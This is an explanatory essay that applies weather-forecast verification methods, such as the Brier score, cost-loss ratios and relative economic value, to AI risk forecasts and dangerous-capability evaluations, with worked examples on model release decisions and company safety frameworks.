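# Judging AI risk forecasts and capability evaluations by their decision value

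## What makes a forecast or a capability test good

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists have studied it since at least 1884, and they learned early to distinguish a forecast's accuracy from its usefulness. People who work on AI risk now need the same distinction. They collect forecasts of when AI models will gain certain abilities, and they test existing models for dangerous abilities. Companies and governments use both the forecasts and the test results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to require and what laws to pass. There is little published work applying the meteorologists' methods to AI, and it is recent, so much of the case for using them there still rests on analogy.

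A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right. *Forecast verification*, the reference website of the World Meteorological Organization's working group on the subject, uses it as an example of a forecast with high quality but little value. People there already expect clear skies, so the forecast doesn't change their plans.

Fog warnings at an airport can be wrong most of the time and still be worth having. In an invented example, an airport has fog on 10 mornings a year. The forecaster warns on 40 mornings and catches 9 of the 10 fogs, so 31 of the warnings are false. The forecaster is right on 333 of 365 mornings, or 91%. A colleague who never warned of fog would be right on 355, or 97%, but would miss all 10 fogs.

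An airline would still want the warnings. *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (Doswell and Brooks, 1998) describes a study of one airline that used airport forecasts to decide whether its planes should carry extra fuel. The fuel costs money and adds weight, but a plane without it must divert if the weather at its destination turns bad. Suppose the extra fuel costs $1,000 a morning and saves $20,000 whenever fog comes. An airline that follows the warnings spends $40,000 on fuel and loses $20,000 on the one missed fog, for a total of $60,000. If it listened to the colleague who never warns, it would lose $200,000.

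### Consistency, quality and value

The standard account of this difference comes from Allan Murphy, an Oregon State University professor and pioneer of forecast verification. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they publish. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers gain by using the forecasts.

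Consistency fails when, for example, a forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 5% announces 30% to avoid blame if the flood comes. A town that evacuates at 20% will then evacuate even though the forecaster sees little danger. Murphy showed by example that consistency directly affects both quality and value. Consistency is also the hardest of the three to check. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, point out that forecasters control it completely, while outsiders have no access to the judgements behind the forecasts. Likewise, an AI company's staff could think a model riskier than their published assessment implies, and readers would have no way to tell.

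A forecast can do well on one aspect of quality and badly on another. Brooks and Doswell give the example of someone who predicts the yearly average high temperature every day. Over a year the errors cancel out, so the predictions are unbiased, but they are not accurate. They also compare a forecaster who makes ten errors of 1 degree with one who makes nine perfect forecasts and one error of 10 degrees. The average size of the error is 1 degree for both, but squaring the errors before averaging and then taking the square root gives 1 for the first and 3.16 for the second. Most users would probably get more from the first forecaster, though even a small error can matter to someone deciding whether to drive when rain may turn to ice.

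Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value", a line that *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) takes as its starting point. Forecasts gain value by influencing what people do, so someone must be able to act on them. Doswell and Brooks give the example of a farmer facing hail. Warnings of severe thunderstorms generally come less than an hour ahead, and a farmer can do very little to protect a standing crop in that time. The farmer's real choice is whether to buy hail insurance, and for that decision the long-run frequency of hail matters more than the accuracy of any day's forecast.

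McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Extreme Weather Bench* that evaluators often skip value because they assume it follows from quality. Their benchmark is a collection of test cases for weather models, including AI ones, and it scores each hazard by what hurts people. For heat waves, it includes the error in the daily minimum temperature, because people cannot cool down on hot nights and more of them may die. This is closer to value than an error averaged over the whole globe, but it still scores only the forecast and doesn't involve anyone's decision. Almost three decades after Murphy's essay, the review *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) reported that nobody had yet developed a standard procedure for evaluating the economic impact of predictions, either for electricity or for forecasting in general.

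### How quality and value come apart

Murphy reported that equal improvements in a forecast's quality can bring very unequal gains in its value, and that value may even fall as a measure of quality rises.

A forecast's value rises nonlinearly with its quality because decisions have thresholds. A fruit grower might spray the trees with water whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%. If a better forecasting model moves the estimate from 2% to 4%, the new figure may be closer to the truth, but the grower still won't spray. A move from 8% to 12% would change the decision. In simplified models of the fruit-frost decision, forecasts have no value until their quality reaches a certain level, and then their value rises more and more steeply as they approach perfection.

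In the airport example, value falls while quality rises. If the airline swaps its forecaster for the colleague who never warns, the share of correct forecasts goes up from 91% to 97%, but the airline loses an extra $140,000 a year. Doswell and Brooks describe the opposite case, where a forecaster can catch more events simply by predicting them more often. This improves a score that counts only the events caught, but users who pay for every false alarm end up worse off. They also imagine a forecast service that is always wrong. An intelligent user would find it quite valuable, because preparing for the opposite of each forecast would always be right.

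Accuracy still matters. Doswell and Brooks think value is unlikely to improve for most users when accuracy declines, however accuracy is measured. Murphy's own claim was also conditional. Value may sometimes fall as measured quality rises if the evaluator doesn't account for the different aspects of quality, because a single number leaves out some kinds of error, and those may be the ones that harm a particular user.

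### Terms and measures

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 20% chance of fog tomorrow. Weather centres get such numbers by running a model many times from slightly different starting points. If fog appears in 10 of 50 runs, the forecast is 20%. Forecasts about AI mostly come from people's judgement, sometimes averaged over a group. Neither fog nor a clear morning would refute a single forecast of 20%, so verifying forecasts requires comparing a set of them with their outcomes.

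The base rate is how often the event happens across all the cases. *Forecast verification* has a made-up year in which rain fell on 105 of 365 days, a base rate of 29%. The forecaster in that example gave a plain yes or no each day, and the results fit in a two-by-two table:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
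| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of rainy days that the forecaster predicted, here 82 out of 105, or 78%. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of dry days for which the forecaster predicted rain, here 38 out of 260, or 15%. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of rain forecasts that turned out wrong, here 38 out of 120, or 32%. The two can differ widely for rare events. At the foggy airport, the false alarm ratio is 78% but the false alarm rate is only 9%, because the year has so many clear mornings.

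Forecasts should be judged both on days when disaster struck and on days when it didn't. An evaluator who looks only at the disasters will favour forecasters who predict disaster all the time, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. McGovern and colleagues guard against it by adding marginal events to their cases of heat waves, freezes and severe storms. Tests for dangerous AI models need the same protection, because a test that flagged every model would look perfect if researchers tried it only on models they knew to be dangerous.

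Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster says 10% on 40 occasions and the event happens on 4 of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. If it happens on 12, the forecaster's 10% really means 30%. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who announced a 29% chance of rain every day of the made-up year would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to sort days into groups where rain is more and less common.

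The Brier score combines these properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 20% to one that does not and 40% to one that does. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, and their average is 0.14. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

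Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

The uncertainty term is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the forecaster cannot change it. In the rainy year it is 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21, which is the whole score of someone who says 29% every day. When the event is rare, the term is close to zero. For something that happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who says 1% every time scores 0.0099, which looks excellent but takes no skill. Many of the harms people fear from AI are similarly rare, so a low Brier score on such questions may take little skill.

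A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating their true probability. The Brier score is proper. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that a harmful event has a 30% chance, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while reporting either 10% or 50% gives 0.25. A score based on the absolute difference is not proper. Under that score, reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, but reporting 0% gives only 0.30. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting that the event will not happen, and the record omits the 30% chance of harm.

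Proper rules therefore encourage Murphy's consistency, as McGovern and colleagues note. In *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) argue that only proper scores give internally consistent evaluations of probability forecasts. But there are many proper rules to choose from, and a forecaster can be honest about a question that doesn't affect anyone's decision.

### Forecasts about AI and tests of AI

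Most AI forecasts estimate when a capability will arrive or how likely a harm is. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that AI models will be able to do all the work of a research engineer by the end of 2028, or a 2% chance that an attack carried out with AI will cut off power to a million people next year. Governments use such numbers to decide how soon they need a law or an inspection body, and companies use them to decide which safeguards to prepare.

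A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, or help someone else do it. Benchmarks are the cheapest kind. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, for instance on virology or breaking into computers, and count the successes. This makes it easy to compare models, although answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. In red-teaming, experts try any method they can think of to get harmful help out of the model or defeat its safeguards. A success shows that this is possible, but a failure is harder to interpret because it depends on how skilled the experts were and how long they tried.

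Human uplift trials measure how much a model adds to a person's abilities. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with or without the model. If 30 of 50 people succeed with the model and 20 of 50 succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. These trials come closest to the situation people worry about, but they are slow and expensive, and with groups this small, chance alone can produce a sizeable difference.

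An evaluation result describes what happened in a past test, such as a model getting 70 of 100 questions right on a certain day with certain instructions and tools. The people deciding on a release need to know what the model will do, or what people will do with it, once it is out. Inferring that from the score is a prediction, even if no one writes down a probability. It can underestimate the risk, because users may find better instructions than the testers did or connect the model to better tools. It can also overestimate the risk, because a would-be attacker still has to obtain materials and avoid the police, which no set of questions covers.

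The two-by-two table therefore applies to tests as well as to forecasts. A hit is a dangerous model that the testers flagged, and a miss is a dangerous model that they cleared. A false alarm holds back a harmless model and its benefits. But the table is much harder to fill in for AI models than for rain. According to *Forecast verification*, meteorologists mostly ignore the errors in their observations, which is reasonable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. Nobody can determine with similar accuracy whether a released model brought someone closer to an attack that never took place.

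An AI forecast can be accurate and still not help anyone make a decision. A prediction that next year's models will beat this year's on most benchmarks is very likely to be right, but it would not change what any regulator does. The same goes for a test showing that a small, old model cannot design a weapon, if everyone was already sure of that. A test that often flags harmless models, however, may still be worth running if rechecking them is easy and missing a dangerous model would be very harmful.

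Scoring should reward information that changes a release or policy decision, and good scores on well-posed questions do not guarantee such information. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists relevance among the main obstacles to using forecasts, since decisions do not always depend on the questions that forecasters can treat rigorously. Asking decision makers how useful they found the evidence is also inadequate. Doswell and Brooks rejected that method for weather services and called for records of the costs and losses that users would have had without the forecasts. For a simple choice between acting and not acting, the key quantity is the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. An evaluator can use this ratio to calculate the relative economic value of a set of forecasts, which is the share of a perfect forecast's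 savings that they deliver to someone who would otherwise know only the base rate.

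## Writing down the decision and the cost of each error

A cost-loss ratio applies to a particular decision, so an evaluator has to write the decision down first. The description should state who decides, their options, the deadline and the event they want to avoid. For example, the chief executive of a hypothetical AI company might have until 1 March to choose whether to release a new model to the public, release it with a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks, offer it only to vetted security firms, or delay it by three months. The event to avoid is a cyberattack within a year of release that does more than $1 billion of damage and that the attackers could not have carried out without the model.

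*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends describing the decision and its context well enough that the decision maker can be accountable for the outcome. Some companies already name the decision maker. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that gives its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" the final say on risk assessments and the release plans that depend on them. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

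The date of the decision is hard to pin down because companies often use a new model internally before they sell it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. A forecast that arrives in time for the public release may be too late for the decision to give staff access.

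The event needs wording that lets someone establish later whether it happened. Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are useful examples. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that both define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies mostly define their thresholds by capabilities instead, such as being able to break into well-defended systems without human help. A capability isn't itself a loss, so the evaluator must estimate the loss that would follow from it. If releasing a model with that ability would raise the chance of a $10 billion attack by 5 percentage points, the expected loss from the release is $500 million. Only the added chance counts, since some attacks would happen without AI.

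### Deriving the cost-loss rule

In the simplest model, the decision maker can pay a cost C for protection, which prevents the whole of a loss L. There are four possible expenses:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Do not act | L | 0 |

Someone who acts pays C either way. Someone who does not act pays L with probability p, for an expected expense of pL. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by L, when:

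p > C/L

This is the standard rule in meteorology. In Palmer and Richardson's example, protection costs a tenth of the loss, so it is worth buying whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. For the airline in the fog example, extra fuel costs $1,000 and saves $20,000 if there is fog, so the threshold is 5%. Fog comes on only 2.7% of mornings, so without a forecast the airline should not carry the extra fuel. When the forecaster gives fog a 10% chance, going without the fuel would cost $2,000 on average, so the airline should pay the $1,000.

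The table also gives the cost of each error. A false alarm wastes C. A miss loses L, but acting would have cost C, so the error itself costs L − C. For the airline, a false alarm costs $1,000 and a miss costs $19,000. The decision threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs, which is again 5%. This version is often easier to use, because people may find it simpler to say how many needless delays they would accept to avoid one disaster than to put a price on either.

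Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, expects low cost-loss ratios to be common for high-impact events. If the potential loss is large and protection is cheap, the probability threshold for acting falls to a few per cent or less, so the useful forecasts are those that distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% one.

### Safeguards that only partly work

An airline that carries enough fuel avoids the whole loss, but AI safeguards are less reliable. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of models from seven companies.

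The rule needs a small extension to cover this. Suppose a safeguard prevents a fraction r of the loss. Someone who acts still pays C, and if the event happens also suffers the remaining (1 − r)L:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C + (1 − r)L | C |
| Do not act | L | 0 |

The expected expense of acting is C + p(1 − r)L, and that of not acting is still pL. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both leaves C on one side and prL on the other, so acting is cheaper when:

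p > C/(rL)

If a safeguard costs 2, the loss is 100 and the safeguard prevents 60% of that loss (r = 0.6), the threshold is 2/60, or 3.3%. With complete protection, it would be 2%. At a forecast of 5%, the safeguard lowers the expected expense from 5 to 4. At 3%, the safeguard raises the expected expense from 3 to 3.2, so it isn't worth buying. A safeguard that prevented less than 2% of the loss would not be worth buying even if the event were certain.

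The threshold for using a weaker safeguard is therefore higher, because money spent on it prevents less harm. The decision maker should also consider stronger measures before accepting the risk.

### Choosing among several actions

A company deciding on a release usually has more than two options. In the invented figures below, the loss is again 100, and the last four columns show each option's expected expense at four forecast probabilities.

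| Action | Cost | Share of loss prevented | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 0% | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Release with safeguards | 2 | 60% | 2.4 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Restrict access | 8 | 90% | 8.1 | 9 | 10.5 | 13 |
| Delay | 12 | 100% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

As the forecast rises, the option with the lowest expected total cost moves down the table. The formula C/(rL) could mislead here because it compares an action only with doing nothing. It gives restricted access a threshold of 8/90, or 8.9%, but at 10% safeguards still have a lower expected total cost. A step down the table is worthwhile when the extra loss it prevents, multiplied by the forecast probability, exceeds its extra cost. Moving from safeguards to restricted access costs 6 more and prevents another 30 in losses, so it is worthwhile above 20%. Moving from restricted access to a delay costs 4 more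 and prevents another 10, so it is worthwhile above 40%.

Anterola and colleagues use a similar idea in their model of cyber risk. They multiply the harm expected from an AI model by a multiplier that depends on how the company releases it. Public access through the company's servers has a multiplier of 1, and vetted access has a lower one. Publishing the weights, the files needed to run the model, can have a multiplier above 1 because users can then copy the model and remove its safety training. If vetted access has a multiplier of 0.1, switching to it from public access prevents 90% of the expected harm.

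A government might require a licence, order a test or block a model's release. A licence takes the applicant time and paperwork, and it prevents harm only if its conditions do. Blocking a model deprives people of its benefits, and may prevent little harm if they can switch to a similar one from abroad. A test prevents no harm by itself, so it is worth ordering only if the result could change whether the government requires a licence or blocks the release.

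### Why the same forecast leads to different choices

Developers, the public and regulators can agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about what to do, because they bear different costs. In this invented case, everyone accepts that a safeguard would prevent 60% of the loss:

| | Cost of safeguard | Loss from event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20 million | $500 million | 6.7% |
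| Public | $30 million | $5 billion | 1.0% |
| Regulator | $45 million | $5 billion | 1.5% |

The developer counts its own spending on one side and its lost sales and legal damages on the other. The public's figures are the developer's plus $10 million for users whose legitimate requests the filter blocks and $4.5 billion for the victims of the attack. The regulator counts all of this plus $15 million for inspections. Given a forecast of 3%, the developer would release the model without the safeguard, while the regulator would order it to add one.

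The developer's costs are easier to see than the public's losses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new monitoring at OpenAI had a computing overhead of about 20%. The company pays for that computing whether or not anything goes wrong.

Making the developer liable for the whole $5 billion would lower its threshold to 0.7%. This is slightly below the public's threshold, because the developer would still ignore the inconvenience to users. Modest fines would lower the threshold much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own safety framework.

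Competition can raise a developer's threshold further. If a rival's model would enable half of the harm anyway, a safeguard that used to prevent 60% of the loss now prevents 30%, and the threshold doubles. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its policy, warning that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The company therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The arithmetic is sound, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. If they all do, each has a high threshold and the public, which bears the combined risk, gets less protection than it would choose.

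### Reading a ratio out of a policy

Few policies state a probability, but their wording suggests how sure someone must be before acting. An evaluator can treat that level of certainty as the threshold and work back to the costs it implies. A rule to act at 5%, for instance, makes sense if the loss that the action would prevent is 20 times its cost. The probabilities below are one possible reading of some common standards:

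| Standard for acting | Probability | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm cannot be ruled out | 2% | 49 times a false alarm |
| Harm is plausible | 10% | 9 times a false alarm |
| Harm is more likely than not | 50% | the same as a false alarm |
| Someone has proved that harm is coming | 95% | a nineteenth of a false alarm |

OpenAI applied the first standard in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal activities that fell short of the new controls. A single decision like this gives only an upper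 limit on the ratio, because if OpenAI's staff thought the chance was 20%, they may also have been willing to act at 2%.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry put the burden of proof on the developer. Once models can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a strong argument means 95% confidence, the developer must act when the chance of such an increase is above 5%. If it means 99%, the threshold is 1%, which implies a loss five times as large for the same safeguards.

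One policy can also require different levels of confidence. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies if the company determines that its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It also applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and finds it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. "Determines" suggests a higher probability than "expects", which suggests a higher probability than "plausible".

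The other extreme would be a law that allowed a government to block a model only after proving in court that catastrophe was imminent. If the court required 95% certainty, that standard would be justified only if wrongly blocking a safe model were 19 times as bad as failing to block a dangerous one. A law that required approval before every release would imply that failing to block a dangerous model is the worse error, since a regulator could withhold approval on much weaker evidence.

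A strict standard for blocking a model can still be consistent with a lax one for monitoring it, because blocking imposes a greater burden. If the burden is 40 times as great and blocking prevents the same loss, its threshold should be 40 times as high, or 80% where monitoring begins at 2%. Lawmakers may also count the danger of giving officials too much power as part of that burden. But requiring a catastrophe to be imminent has a drawback that the probability alone doesn't capture. Thieves may have copied the model by then, in which case blocking it would prevent much less of the loss.

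### How precise the published thresholds are

Reviewers have found most company frameworks too vague to calculate a ratio with confidence. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. None of the companies expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, or described how it had chosen that level of risk. Most thresholds were defined by phrases such as "meaningful uplift", with no amount specified.

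A few companies did give figures for severity. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A fully effective safeguard that costs $20 million has a ratio of 2% against a loss of $1 billion, but only 0.01% against a loss of $200 billion. The value of r is also unclear, since no company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get round them.

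These scores describe documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. Some of the documents have also changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the new version is no more exact about tests. The company writes that it cannot yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too.

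Companies' thresholds are no easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected, so the same model could cross the first and not the second. Anthropic's February policy had no cyber threshold. Ziosi and colleagues add that some companies stop a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards. The same wording can therefore imply quite different ratios. They also found that companies often leave out the safety margin for tests that underestimate a model, which European guidance calls for. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone.

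### Whether the costs can be known

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows these costs. Palmer and Richardson accept that a loss may include human suffering, but their method still requires a number for it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are, and that some harms, such as human rights violations, are hard to quantify. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical threshold. Even for cyber risk, many of their inputs were illustrative values they chose themselves.

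But a company that leaves the numbers out still makes the judgement. If it releases a model without a safeguard, it has acted as though the safeguard cost more than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that when companies do not state how much risk they accept, their choice of safeguards still sets the level, and outsiders find it harder to challenge.

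The ratio can also affect which forecasts are worth using. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applied the cost-loss model to four formulas for combining several probabilities into one, with C as the cost of sending a case for review. In one setting, the four did equally well at a ratio of 0.5. At 0.2, decisions based on a simple or geometric average cost more than necessary, in one case 0.182 of the loss per decision, compared with an achievable minimum of 0.165. Without considering the ratio, an evaluator could not tell whether the choice of formula mattered.

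A rough range for the loss is often enough to make the decision. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose the event is that a new model raises this by 1% for a year, and that a $20 million safeguard would prevent 60% of the increase. The loss is then between $1 billion and $10 billion, which puts the threshold between 3.3% and 0.33%. Whatever the true loss within that range, the company should add the safeguard if forecasters put the chance at 5%, and should not if they put it at 0.1%. Uncertainty about the loss affects the decision only when the forecast falls between the two thresholds, and a better estimate is worth paying for only in that case. For possible losses as large as human extinction, the range may be too wide to determine the decision.

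A different objection is that some risks are unacceptable whatever it costs to avoid them. Safety regulators in other industries often divide risks into those that no benefit can justify, those that people should reduce as far as reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. A decision maker who takes this view can first set a maximum probability of catastrophe and use the cost-loss rule only below it. That maximum needs its own justification and belongs in the written description of the decision, along with C, L and r.

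## Calculating what a set of forecasts is worth

The airline in the fog example spends $60,000 a year if it follows the forecaster's warnings, and loses $200,000 if it knows only the base rate and so never carries extra fuel. With perfect forecasts, it would carry extra fuel only on the 10 foggy mornings, for $10,000. Compared with knowing only the base rate, perfect forecasts would save $190,000 and the real forecasts save $140,000, so the real forecasts have a relative economic value of 140/190, or 74%.

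In general:

V = (expense with base rate only − expense with forecast) / (expense with base rate only − expense with perfect forecast)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast that saves no more than using the base rate alone has a value of 0. If the value is negative, the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

### Deriving the formula

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, writes V in terms of the hit rate H, the false alarm rate F, the base rate s and the cost-loss ratio α. It is easiest to divide every expense by the loss L, so that acting costs α and an unprotected event costs 1. The average expenses per case are then:

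| What the user knows | What the user does | Average expense |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Always acts or never acts, whichever is cheaper | min(α, s) |
| The forecast | Acts on every warning | Hsα + F(1 − s)α + (1 − H)s |
| A perfect forecast | Acts only when the event is coming | sα |

The middle row adds up the hits, the false alarms and the misses. Hits make up a share Hs of all cases and false alarms a share F(1 − s), and the user pays α for each. Misses make up (1 − H)s, and each costs the full loss. Putting the three expenses into the definition of V gives:

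V = [min(α, s) − Fα(1 − s) + Hs(1 − α) − s] / [min(α, s) − sα]

H and F describe the forecasts, s describes the event and α describes the user. The same forecasts therefore have a different value for each user, and the value curve plots V against α. Richardson shows that the formula also holds for partial protection if α is redefined as the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting prevents, which is the C/(rL) threshold for imperfect safeguards.

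V is a share of the possible savings, so it can be high even when the forecasts save little money. It also leaves out the price of the forecasts. The forecasts save the airline $140,000 a year, so the airline should cancel the contract if the forecaster charged more than that.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The classic data for this calculation come from Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps. From March to May 1884, Finley predicted, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy's history *The Finley Affair* (1996) gives the pooled results:

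| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

But Finley's forecasts could still have saved people money. A railway that could halt its trains for $1,000, and so avoid $20,000 of damage if a tornado came, would have an α of 5%. Without forecasts, it would never halt the trains, and the 51 tornadoes would cost it $1,020,000. If it followed Finley's forecasts, it would pay $100,000 for 100 halts and lose $460,000 in the 23 tornadoes he missed, for a total of $560,000. With perfect forecasts, it would pay only $51,000, for 51 halts. Finley's forecasts would therefore save the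 railway $460,000 out of a possible $969,000, so V is 47%.

Repeating the calculation for other users traces out the value curve:

| Cost-loss ratio | Cheapest policy without forecasts | Value of Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Always act | −69% |
| 1% | Always act | 15% |
| 1.8% | Either | 52% |
| 5% | Never act | 47% |
| 10% | Never act | 39% |
| 20% | Never act | 20% |
| 50% | Never act | −86% |

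Finley's forecasts have positive value only for users whose cost-loss ratios are between 0.85% and 28%. The table of results gives both limits, which are how often a tornado followed each type of forecast. A tornado came 23 times in 2,703 (0.85%) after he forecast none, and 28 times in 100 after he forecast one. A user with a ratio of 0.5% should act even after a forecast of no tornado, and a user with a ratio of 50% should not act even after a warning, so the forecasts can't help either of them.

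The peak is at the base rate, 1.8%, where always acting and never acting cost the same and knowing the base rate helps the user least. The formula simplifies there to V = H − F, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Finley's hit rate was 54.9% and his false alarm rate was 2.6%, so the peak is 52%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed the same measure in November 1884 and got 0.523 for Finley's forecasts. Murphy thinks Peirce's paper may contain the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth.

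Finley warned that the 800 or so stations reporting tornadoes could not cover the districts fully. If 10 of the 72 false alarms were tornadoes that nobody reported, the upper limit would rise from 28% to 38%. Evaluators of AI forecasts should expect larger errors of this kind, since companies and victims may keep attacks secret.

Low cost-loss ratios matter most in practice. Richardson collected published ratios of 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for protecting orchards, 1–12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a machine-learning weather model, likewise focused on ratios of about 1% to 20% for severe weather.

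### Why probabilities serve more users

Whoever makes a yes/no forecast has to choose how likely the event must be before the forecast becomes a yes, and that threshold suits some users better than others. Users who get the probability instead can apply their own threshold.

Richardson compared the value of yes-or-no and probability forecasts using the ensemble, or set of model runs, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The forecasts were for more than 1 millimetre of rain in a day, made five days ahead. A yes-or-no forecast from a single run gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave nothing to those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from the whole ensemble were worth more to every user, and many who had got nothing from the single run now benefited. Palmer and Richardson found that even the centre's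 high-resolution forecast had no value for users with very low or very high ratios.

Users get this benefit only if they choose the right threshold. In Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, a user with a ratio of 0.1 who acted at a probability of 10% received 40% of the value of perfect temperature forecasts. With a threshold of 50%, the forecasts were worth nothing to the same user.

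An invented example shows how this could work for AI. Forecasters estimate the chance that each of 1,000 planned model releases will lead to a major cyberattack. They give 800 of them a 1% chance, 150 a 10% chance and 50 a 50% chance. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so attacks follow 8, 15 and 25 of the releases, 48 in all. The developer, regulator and public have the thresholds worked out earlier for a safeguard that prevents 60% of the loss, and a small company has a much higher one. The last two columns show the value of the forecasts if everyone adds the safeguard at 10% or more, and if everyone waits for 50%:

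| User | Threshold | Act at 10% or more | Act only at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.0% | 0% | −142% |
| Regulator | 1.5% | 28% | −61% |
| Developer | 6.7% | 60% | 48% |
| Small company | 30% | −60% | 30% |

If the forecasters published only a list of "dangerous" releases, they would have to pick one of these columns. A 50% cutoff would suit the small company and harm the regulator, while a 10% cutoff would do the reverse. Publishing the probabilities lets each user choose the better column. The public still gains nothing, because even the safest group of releases has a 1% risk, which equals the public's threshold. To help the public, the forecasters would have to identify releases with a risk below 1%.

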